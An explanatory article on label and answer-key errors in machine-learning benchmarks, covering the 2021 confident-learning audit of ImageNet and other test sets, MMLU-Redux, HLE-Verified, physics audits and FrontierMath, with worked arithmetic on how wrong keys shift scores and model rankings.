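# Checking machine-learning benchmarks for label errors before trusting their scores

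## What label errors are, and the 2021 audit of ten test sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare machine-learning models. An item may be a photograph to classify, an exam question or a programming task. Its answer key is the label, reference answer or set of software tests that the benchmark uses to decide what is correct. People write these keys or the scripts that generate them, and they make mistakes. A label error is an item whose key is wrong, such as a photograph of a tiger labeled "tiger cat". Flawed items also include ambiguous questions, questions with several correct answers, and items whose graders misjudge correct work. The error rate is the share of a benchmark's items that are flawed, and interpreting it requires knowing which kinds of flaw it counts.

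Wrong keys can shift a model's score, and they can change which of two models ranks higher. The first happens far more easily than the second. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the correctly keyed items, and m the rate at which its answers happen to match the wrong keys. The score is then

s = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, and a model gets 99% of the other items right but never matches a wrong label. It scores 94.05%, with the other 5.95% of items recorded as failures. Mislabeled items make up 84% of those failures (5 of the 5.95 percentage points), so anyone who studies them to find the model's weaknesses will mostly be looking at label errors.

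Label errors are less likely to change the order of two models, because the same mislabelled items count against both. If e = 10% and two models have accuracies of 95% and 93% on the correctly labelled items, those items contribute 85.5 points to the stronger model's score and 83.7 to the weaker one's. To overtake, the weaker model has to make up more than 1.8 points on the mislabelled items, so it must match the wrong labels over 18 percentage points more often than the stronger model does. At e = 2%, the required difference would be 98 percentage points. No model could achieve this if the wrong labels were random, but it becomes possible when the errors follow a pattern that one model has learned, for example from training data labelled by the same process.

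### How the 2021 audit found its errors

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the main early measurement of label errors across many benchmarks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten of the most-cited public datasets, six of images, three of text and one of sound. There were too many items to check by hand (one dataset holds 50 million drawings), so they flagged possible errors automatically and then paid people to review them. They flagged these using confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) had already tried on training images in *Confident Learning*.

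Confident learning needs the given labels and a model's probability of each class for every item. These probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the model has not trained on the item, because it might then just repeat the label it saw. For most of the datasets, the team trained a model on the training set, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on all but one part of the test set and used it to predict labels for the part left out. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that was the standard test of image recognition for a decade, they used a ready-made network called ResNet-50.

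The method next sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives that class over the items labelled with it. An item labelled i counts as truly j if its probability for j reaches the threshold for j. If several classes qualify, the item counts as the most probable one. For example, if the model gives "tiger" an average probability of 0.7 on images labelled tiger, then an image labelled "cheetah" with a tiger probability of 0.8 counts as "labelled cheetah, truly tiger". Counting all items this way fills a square table of given labels against true ones. Rescaling the table so that each row total is proportional to the number of items with that label, and the whole table sums to 1, gives an estimate of the joint distribution of given and true labels. The diagonal holds the correct labels, and the other cells sum to the estimated share of errors, ρ.

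This count of errors does not identify the mislabelled items, so the method ranks the items by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. In a test set of n items, it flags the ρn items with the lowest margins. The method assumes that the chance of a mislabel depends only on the true class and not on the particular image. That assumption is reasonable for tigers and cheetahs, but less so for unusual pictures. The false alarms included a close crop of part of a sewing machine and an aeroplane seen from its own cockpit.

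Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at each flagged item. They saw it beside examples of the given class and of the class the model predicted, in random order, and chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the given label, that label counted as an error. For two very large datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a sample. The human check cost $1,623 in total.

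| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Checked flags that workers confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
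| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The plain average of the ten error rates is 3.3%. On average, workers confirmed 51% of the flags, though the table shows that this share varies widely between datasets. The error rates also include examples whose given label may not be wrong. Of the 2,916 ImageNet images counted as errors, a majority of workers preferred the model's label for 1,428, thought both labels fitted for 597, and thought neither fitted for 293. They reached no majority on the other 598. Workers also reached no majority on 552 of the 725 "errors" in the IMDB reviews, perhaps more because the reviews were lukewarm than because the labels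 were wrong.

### Why 3.3% is a lower bound

Nobody had yet checked the items that the method had not flagged. The team did this for ImageNet in a second study, in which three authors and an experienced labeller acted as experts. They reviewed 934 flagged images and 1,000 random unflagged ones without knowing which were which, and spent about 67 seconds on each, compared with five for the crowd workers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since unflagged images make up 89% of the set, the missed errors come to about 14% of all images. Adding the 6% already found gives an estimate of about 20% for ImageNet.

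Much of the jump from 6% to 20% comes from the wider sense of "error". Of the 16 points, 9.1 were images where both the given label and another one fitted. Without such images, flagged or unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues' counts give roughly 11%. A much larger effort five years later, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues' *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), produced a similar figure. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images and drew a box round every noticeable object from the 1,000 classes. The study found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images deserve more than one label.

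Even careful correctors disagree. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared the earlier corrections and found that only 33% of the images had identical labels from all the studies that had reviewed them. Part of the problem is overlapping classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and part is how the images were labeled. The original workers saw an image with one proposed label and only had to say whether it showed that object. A tiger proposed as a "tiger cat" could easily pass, and many did, in both the training and test images, so a model can learn the wrong label and match it on the test.

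### Did the errors change any ranking?

According to the 2021 paper's title, label errors "destabilize" benchmarks. Its authors tested this with 34 pretrained image classifiers, now of historical interest, from the PyTorch and Keras software libraries. They compared original accuracy, the score against the published labels, with corrected accuracy, the score after they fixed or removed the known errors. Across the full corrected ImageNet set, the models' ranking barely changed.

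Correcting the labels greatly changed the models' ranking on the 1,428 images with a clear replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked 1st of 34 on these images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from 34th to 1st. The effect on total scores was small because these images make up only 2.9% of the test. NASNet matched the wrong labels on 19.6% of them and ResNet-18 on 6.5%, a 13-point difference that gave NASNet an advantage of about 0.4 points in total score.

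"Destabilize" therefore refers to what would happen on a noisier test set. The researchers simulated one by removing correctly labelled images at random, which increased the share of images that had originally been mislabelled. According to the paper, ResNet-18 passes ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels once that share rises from 2.9% to about 9%.

The 9% figure appears to depend heavily on which copy of ResNet-50 is used. ResNet-18 leads on the mislabelled images by 8.7 points against the PyTorch copy and by 15.6 against the Keras copy. For the lines to cross at 9%, ResNet-50 must lead on all the other images by only 0.9 or 1.5 points, respectively. The accuracies usually given for the two PyTorch models are about 70% and 76%, and a six-point lead would put the crossing near 40%. The 9% seems to fit only a much weaker copy of ResNet-50, perhaps the Keras one. The simulation also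 may not represent careless labelling, which adds wrong labels to easy images too, whereas the simulation adds weight to the confusing images that this audit caught.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, if mislabelling depends only on the true class and each class keeps its correct label often enough, a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels also has the highest possible accuracy on clean ones. Confident learning also assumes that mislabelling depends only on the true class. The theorem concerns the best possible classifier, so it doesn't show whether a finite test set with noisy labels would rank two imperfect classifiers correctly.

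### Is the reversal built in?

The reversal itself is open to doubt because the "corrected" labels are ResNet-50 predictions that people accepted. An image entered the mislabelled subset only if ResNet-50's probabilities counted against the given label and most workers then chose the only alternative offered, which was the class ResNet-50 preferred. A model that tends to make the same predictions as ResNet-50 should therefore do well on this subset, while a stronger model that makes different predictions should lose points, sometimes for correct answers. The workers did accept ResNet-50's label too often. On the images that both groups saw, they favoured it for 25%, and the experts for only 18%. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) write in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* that annotators lean towards confirming a proposed class, and *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) reports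 a significant bias of this kind in its own pipeline. Showing the given label alongside the proposed one, as the 2021 audit did, should reduce this bias, but it cannot introduce a third class that neither the original labels nor ResNet-50 had suggested.

The test's design suggests that part of the reversal is built in, but the published scores only partly support this. The PyTorch ResNet-50 comes 2nd on the corrected labels, just behind a smaller ResNet, but the Keras version comes 28th. PyTorch models take all of the top twelve places, while NASNet came from Keras, so some of its fall may be due to the software rather than its size. The paper's suggestion that small models resist learning label noise fits poorly with the bottom of the table, where two versions of the small SqueezeNet come 32nd and 33rd and the old AlexNet comes last. Smaller networks also did better when the test was repeated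 on CIFAR-10, but that subset had only 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

A better test uses corrected labels that do not come from a single network. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected candidate labels from six varied models and had five people judge each candidate. Among the weaker half of the classifiers they compared, accuracy on the new labels rose with accuracy on the old ones at a slope of 0.86. Among the stronger half the slope fell to 0.51, so recent progress looked smaller on the new labels but did not reverse. They also found direct evidence that strong models had learned patterns in how the original labels were chosen. Most images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all separate classes. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original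 label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

The reversal appears in a different form in the 2026 relabelling. Volkov and colleagues list ten models' accuracies on 2,763 images that show a single class and whose original label is wrong. EVA-02, the best of the ten overall at 91%, gets 36% of these right, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model with 78% overall, gets 46%. The four models trained on ImageNet's labels all score between 35.6% and 36.7% on these images, regardless of their overall accuracy. Model size seems to matter little. The scores depend on whether a model learned from ImageNet's labels, although the annotators saw suggestions from other models, which may have influenced their choices. On the full set, correcting the labels adds about 5 points to GPT-5.4's score and 0.05 to EVA-02's. The top two models keep their places, and a third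 ImageNet-trained model drops from 3rd to 5th, behind two that learned from image captions.

The 2021 reversal did appear in the scores, but it is weak evidence that small models are better.

### Images that every model gets wrong

By late 2026 the more pressing problem was label errors in benchmarks that had been made harder on purpose. When models do too well on a benchmark, its builders often make a harder version from the items that current models still fail. A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its label is wrong, and this filter keeps both kinds. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured what such a filter collects by running 103 public classifiers over ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Guo treated the 2026 relabelling as the truth, and by that standard 11.1% of the images with a settled annotation have a wrong label.

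Of the images that one ResNet-50 gets wrong, 28% have a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 of these with a settled annotation, 61% have a wrong label (69% if the 2020 relabelling is taken as the truth). Another 26% are correctly labelled but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are what someone building a hard test wants, which is a correctly labelled image of one object where no model names a class that is actually present. Each time the filter for images that classifiers get wrong is tightened to let half as many through, the share with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4.

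Unanimous failure is therefore a fair sign that a label is wrong, but by Guo's figures the 61% amounts to only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set. The link between model failure and wrong labels also varies with the images and the filter. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection built by the same procedure, 67% of the images that all 66 models failed were mislabelled, compared with the 46% predicted from the ImageNet trend. ImageNet-A, another hard set, had about 10% wrong labels in a sample that one person checked, no more than ImageNet itself. Its builders had people pick out clear images after the filtering, and its filter allowed only 200 possible answers.

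ImageNet-Hard, built from images that one model misclassified under 324 different crops, has much worse labels. In the half taken from ImageNet, 32% of the images have no correct label among the accepted answers. The effect on scores depends on how the labels are corrected. If the new labels are added to the old ones as accepted answers, the best model's score rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. If only classes present in the image are accepted, its score rises from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that contain at least one class, because it also loses credit for answers that matched wrong labels. Under this stricter rule, the ranking of the 103 models stays close to the original. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, is 0.93, and no model in the top ten moves by more than two places.

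Guo also gives a rough measure of how much models benefit from proposing the corrections themselves. On a sample of the whole benchmark, two AI judges chose among labels suggested by three models. Correction raised those three models' scores by 9.6 points and other top models' scores by 8.7. That advantage is small, but it may have been larger in the 2021 audit, where a single network proposed all the corrections.

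## Errors in MMLU, and what MMLU-Redux found

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, was for several years the best-known test of language models. It has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from free online sources such as exam papers and textbook quizzes, and left little record of how they did it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all quoted MMLU scores for their models. The best models eventually passed 90%, and at that level wrong answer keys can account for many of the remaining failures. In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained pointed out questions with missing context or wrong answers, but nobody had counted these errors systematically.

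### How the reviewers worked

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, built MMLU-Redux by drawing 100 questions at random from each subject and reviewing all 5,700 by hand. Because they sampled at random, their count does not depend on which questions an automatic method flags, unlike the 2021 audit's. The 14 reviewers, whom the paper describes as human experts, were also its authors. They searched the web for the exact question and options. If they found the source, they compared its answer with MMLU's key and judged which to follow. Otherwise they looked for evidence in sources such as textbooks and government websites, and they could mark a question as needing more expertise than they had.

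The reviewers classified each question with a decision tree. They asked whether the question was clear and complete, then whether the options were clear, then how many options were correct. If exactly one was correct, they checked whether it matched the answer key. They stopped at the first check a question failed, so a question with several faults got only one error type.

Some of the wrong answers in MMLU's key are absurd, such as sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Other errors arose when software copied the questions. In some college chemistry questions that ran over several lines in the original, part of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which is missing.

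### How much of MMLU is flawed

| Error type | Found in the 5,700 | Found in Virology (of 100) | Estimated share of all MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 132 | 14 | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | 25 | 2 | 0.44% |
| No correct answer | 35 | 4 | 0.62% |
| Several correct answers | 39 | 4 | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 107 | 33 | 1.42% |
| All flawed questions | 338 | 57 | 6.49% |

Gema and colleagues write that more than 9% of the questions in their sample are flawed, but the counts in their appendix add up to 338 of 5,700, or 5.9%. The 9% is probably left over from an earlier version with fewer subjects, since another appendix still describes a dataset of thirty subjects. They also give the share of Virology questions with wrong answer keys as 30% in the text and 33% in a figure caption, and the appendix supports the 33%.

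The 6.49% is an estimate for the whole of MMLU. The sample gives every subject 100 questions, but the subjects range in size from 100 questions to 1,534, so the team weighted each subject's error rate by its size:

error rate = Σ (questions in subject ÷ 14,042) × (share of its sample that is flawed)

Virology, with 166 questions and a 57% error rate, contributes about 95 flawed questions. Professional law, with 1,534 questions and an 18% error rate, contributes about 276, or 30% of the estimated total of 912. Most of the flawed law questions have several correct answers, and questions throughout the subject assume US law without always making that clear. Because the law estimate rests on only 100 questions and makes up so much of the total, the 6.49% estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.5% to 7.5%.

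In MMLU, 1.42% of questions have a strictly wrong answer key, and half of the 107 wrong keys in the sample come from virology and college chemistry. Flaws of all kinds seem rarer in science and mathematics. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, a 2026 psychometric audit, matched these reviews to its own pool of questions and found flaws in 4.7% of the science, technology and mathematics questions and 7.0% of the rest.

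### How far the reviewers agreed

Three reviewers went through five of the worst subjects independently so that the team could measure agreement with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category, then

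κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement on whether a question is flawed at all had a kappa of 1.0 in formal logic, 0.95 in college chemistry, 0.71 in logical fallacies, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

A kappa of 0.64 leaves a good deal of room for disagreement. Suppose two reviewers each call 17 of 100 questions flawed, which is the rate in the human sexuality subject. They would agree on about 72 questions by chance, and on about 90 with a kappa of 0.64. Most of those 90 are questions that both consider fine, and each reviewer confirms only about 12 of the other's 17 flawed questions. Reviewers agree more when they can work out the answer than when the fault is in the wording, and unclear questions are the largest group in the table. The published figures do not cover the other 52 subjects.

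### Did the corrections change the ranking?

Gema and colleagues argue that the errors are serious enough to change how models rank. Their main example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which moves from 16th in Virology on all questions to 1st on the clean ones. But only 43 of the reviewed Virology questions are clean. Llama shares first place with three other models at 0.93, or 40 correct answers. The three models in 5th place scored 0.91, or 39 correct, and the last of the ten models in the comparison got 37 right.

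The starting rank is also misleading. The "after" ranks stop at 10, but the "before" ranks go up to 56, so they must come from a longer list, evidently the leaderboard of HELM, Stanford's project for evaluating language models under common conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* contains answers from 71 models. Among the ten models in the comparison, Llama actually moved from 8th to a four-way tie for 1st, with three questions separating first place from last.

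A more basic problem is that some of the "before" and "after" scores cannot come from the same set of answers. College chemistry has 100 questions, and the team reviewed them all and found 75 clean. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.53 before, which is 53 correct answers, and 0.76 after, which is 57, but removing questions cannot add correct answers. In human sexuality, GPT-4 drops from 0.91 to 0.43, which the paper presents as evidence of how much the errors matter. A score of 0.91 on the subject's 131 questions means about 12 wrong answers, so GPT-4 should have at least 71 of the 83 clean questions right, or 0.86. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro goes the other way, from 0.37 to 0.94.

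Differences in prompts, refusals to answer, or software that misread the answers are more likely explanations than wrong answer keys. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), for example, reports that Claude 3 replied in full sentences until HELM's staff added an instruction to give a single letter.

The effect on scores still holds. All ten models gain between 26 and 36 points in Virology when the flawed questions are removed, which is too large and too consistent to be a quirk of one model's prompt. The models know more virology than the original 60% suggested. The total score changes little, because Virology makes up only 1.2% of MMLU, and even a 36-point gain there adds less than half a point overall.

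No one has shown that these errors change how models rank on the whole benchmark, and the arithmetic in the previous section makes large changes unlikely. With 1.42% of keys wrong, a model that is one point less accurate on the other questions would have to match the wrong keys about 69 percentage points more often to tie. If every kind of flaw is counted, the share rises to 6.49%, and the required difference is still 14 points. Models separated by a tenth of a point could easily swap places, though. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested this directly on four medical benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys of the hardest questions and judged 125 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing all 125 did not change the order of the twelve models. Sixty-five of them could not have changed it, because every model had missed them, but the other 60 were among the questions on which the four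 leading models disagreed.

Gema and colleagues also suggest that some models had memorised MMLU's answers. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the key at least as often on flawed questions as on clean ones, which they treat as a sign of possible contamination, where models have seen the questions or answers in training. A simpler explanation is that many of the flawed questions have several correct answers, including 11 of the 18 in law and 9 of the 13 in formal logic. A model can match the key on these by choosing a correct answer. Only three questions in the two samples have a wrong key, too few to support a claim about memorisation.

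### Using models to find the errors

More than 8,000 MMLU questions remained unreviewed, so the team tested whether language models could review them. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B each question with its options and answer key, and asked the models to label it "ok" or "not ok". They tried plain prompts, prompts with examples, prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts with five passages retrieved from Wikipedia or a collection of web text.

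Two numbers describe such a flagging method. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are truly flawed, and recall (R) is the share of all flawed items that get flagged. The team's main measure combines them and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Without retrieved text, no model got above 49% recall. Claude 3 Opus with Wikipedia passages reached 83% recall and had the best F2, 41.9 out of 100. Its published scores imply a precision of around 15%, so roughly six of every seven flags were false alarms. Results also varied greatly with the prompt. In formal logic, where the human reviewers agreed perfectly, Claude 3 Opus's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 55.8 when it reasoned step by step from instructions alone and zero when the prompt included examples.

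Models have since become far better at a related task, detecting errors in policy research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports recall of about 30% for the first reasoning models and, in July 2026, 99% for one model on a pool of single errors. Checking a research paper differs from checking an exam key, but such high recall would have been hard to predict from the 2024 results.

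In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used a simpler signal to look for errors in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers settled 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different answer from the models on the other.

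One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when the US imports a Chinese entertainment system. The correct answer according to the answer key is that both fall. The twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook result, because the purchase raises domestic spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new. Six cases remain unresolved. As a flagging method, unanimity therefore had a precision of at least 91% here, but its recall was poor. Of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the questions tested, the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34, or 40%. A single dissenting model is enough to leave an error unflagged, and a model may dissent because it has learned the wrong key or made its own mistake.

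Together, the two reviews have found 114 wrong keys in these 5,406 questions, or 2.1%. If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it found suggest a total of about 160, or 2.9%. Even that estimate may be low, because both methods are likely to catch the same obvious errors.

Twelve models agreeing is weaker evidence than twelve independent experts agreeing, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. For models that read images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found a figure of 64–74%, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to remove the connection. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looks at medical questions on which eight candidate answers, apparently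 all from the same model, agreed. The shared answer disagreed with the key on 13% to 22% of these questions in three benchmarks, and on 79% in a much harder one. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it would be rash to assume that most are. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports checking by hand three disputed questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and finding independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one.

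The method probably works so well on MMLU because the questions are now easy for the best models. When twelve strong models all choose the same answer to an easy question and it differs from the key, the key is most likely wrong. On a hard question, the models may all be wrong because they lack the same piece of knowledge.

### How researchers use MMLU now

MMLU no longer separates the strongest models well, but it remains useful for studying smaller ones and as a source of research data. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses it to test a method for reducing overconfident errors in models such as Gemma 2 9B, which answers about 67% of the questions correctly. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses how 4,272 models, nearly all community-made variants, answered 13,232 MMLU questions. Gema and colleagues point out that some of the original errors remain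 in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor built partly from the same questions.

MMLU-Redux is now used as a benchmark itself. LLM Stats' *MMLU-Redux Leaderboard* lists 47 models, led by three from Alibaba's Qwen family with scores of 95.0%, 94.9% and 94.5%. The gap between first and third is fewer than 30 questions. Scores also depend on whether the evaluator filtered out the flawed questions, which remain in the dataset with their original keys and a column marking the error type. Without that filter, a model that answered every clean question correctly but never matched the key on a flawed one would score 94.1% and rank below all three.

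## Audits of harder benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Many harder tests contain only questions that current models failed. This filter raises the share of wrong answer keys, as Guo's ImageNet figures showed. Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong keys, and models solve 90% of the sound questions but match none of the wrong keys. The builders discard the 855 questions that models solved, leaving 95 sound questions and 50 with wrong keys. The share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%.

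Filtering with stronger models leaves a larger share of wrong keys in the benchmark. If the models had solved only 20% of the sound questions, 760 of those would have survived, and the 50 questions with wrong keys would have made up 6% of the benchmark. The filter removes easy questions unless their keys are wrong, so the questions with wrong keys should turn out easier than the rest once somebody corrects the keys, which auditors can check.

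### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), organized by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The organizers used this kind of filter, accepting questions that leading models had failed, and gave reviewers at most five minutes to check each one (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Reviewers may be able to tell in five minutes whether a question is clear, but they can rarely work out a graduate-level answer in that time.

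In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI analysis. It found that published research conflicted with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder reported the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

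HLE's organizers replied in a revised version of their paper. In their own checks, experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from how many objections it takes to reject a key. If one dissenting expert is enough, Phan and colleagues' 18% becomes 25%, which is almost inside FutureHouse's margin. The two groups also relied on different evidence. A published paper can contradict an answer that rests on a contributor's own unpublished lab work, and the answer may still be right. (Such a question is a doubtful test item anyway, since nobody else can confirm the answer.)

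Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team from Alibaba that included its Qwen group, then went through the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They found 668 questions sound as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the rationale (the worked explanation) separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. To repair flawed questions, two outside teams independently proposed fixes, models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose among them or combined them. The original answer to one medical question located the damage that had paralyzed an eye nerve in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where that nerve starts.

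Not all of the other 1,832 questions, 73% of the exam, have wrong keys. Many of the revisions changed only the rationale, which does not affect scoring. The published scores include separate results for the text-only questions whose wording or key changed, which gives a rough idea of how many revisions changed more than the rationale.

| Model | All text-only questions, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed, corrected |
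|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

A model's score on the unchanged questions should stay about the same, so its overall gain should equal its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 overall, which puts their share at 26%. The other models' gains imply shares between 24% and 29%. If the share is similar for questions with images, about 650 of the 1,143 revisions changed the question or the answer key, and the rest changed only the rationale. The 689 uncertain questions must contain further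 errors, but nobody knows how many.

The paper's abstract mentions eight models and average gains of 7 to 10 points, while its results table lists these seven, with gains of 7.8 to 11.5. No model overtakes another. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores in both columns, which may be a copying error. Alibaba builds Qwen, so it was correcting a test used to evaluate its own model, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than the other models typically did.

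A bigger worry is that models helped write the new answer keys. Grok 4.1 gets 43% of the changed questions right after correction, compared with about 24% of the others. The filter would produce such a gap, since it let in easy questions with wrong keys. But so would reviewers leaning towards the models' answers, and these scores are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### What happens when auditors check only the failures

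Physics has the highest error rate of any part of HLE. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions. Physics PhD students then reviewed the 98 questions it never got right. They blamed the question or the answer key for 86 of these failures, the automatic grader for four and the model for eight.

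One of the 86 asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄, where the θs are angles between stars. The answer key gives −√2. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and a reader could reject this key without doing any physics. The question's author had the right formula but made an arithmetic error at the end, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

The 86 flawed questions are 88% of those the students reviewed but only 43% of all 202. The 43% is a minimum, because nobody checked the questions the model got right.

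Removing the 86 questions judged flawed raised GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model averaged about 96 correct answers on the original 202 questions and about 91 on the remaining 116, so the score rose only because the team divided by a smaller number. That is reasonable if all 86 really are flawed, but it does not show how the model would do on repaired versions of them.

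This way of choosing questions also favors GPT-5.6-Sol, much as the 2021 ImageNet audit may have favored models that resembled ResNet-50. Ansari and colleagues removed flawed questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them. If GPT-5.6-Sol matched a wrong answer key and another model gave the right answer, the question stayed in and counted against the other model. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0, and some of that growth may come from the selection.

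The reviewers also found it hard to tell whether the benchmark or the model was wrong. Two of them reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and reached different verdicts on 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model, and a third review was needed to settle the disagreement. The reviewers could also see the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

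The same team's work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, is better evidence that flawed questions lower scores, because experts checked every question, whether or not a model had failed it. They found flaws in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same questions, and the top three models in the comparison stayed in the same order.

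### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows that a benchmark can contain errors simply because it is hard to check. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and verifying its answer may take a reviewer nearly as long as solving it from scratch. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* and reported second reviews of a random subsample, in which about 1 problem in 20 had errors that needed correcting. They called this rate comparable to ImageNet's.

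On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had checked the flags. It released version 2 on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. That left 338, so the changes affected 42% of the original 350.

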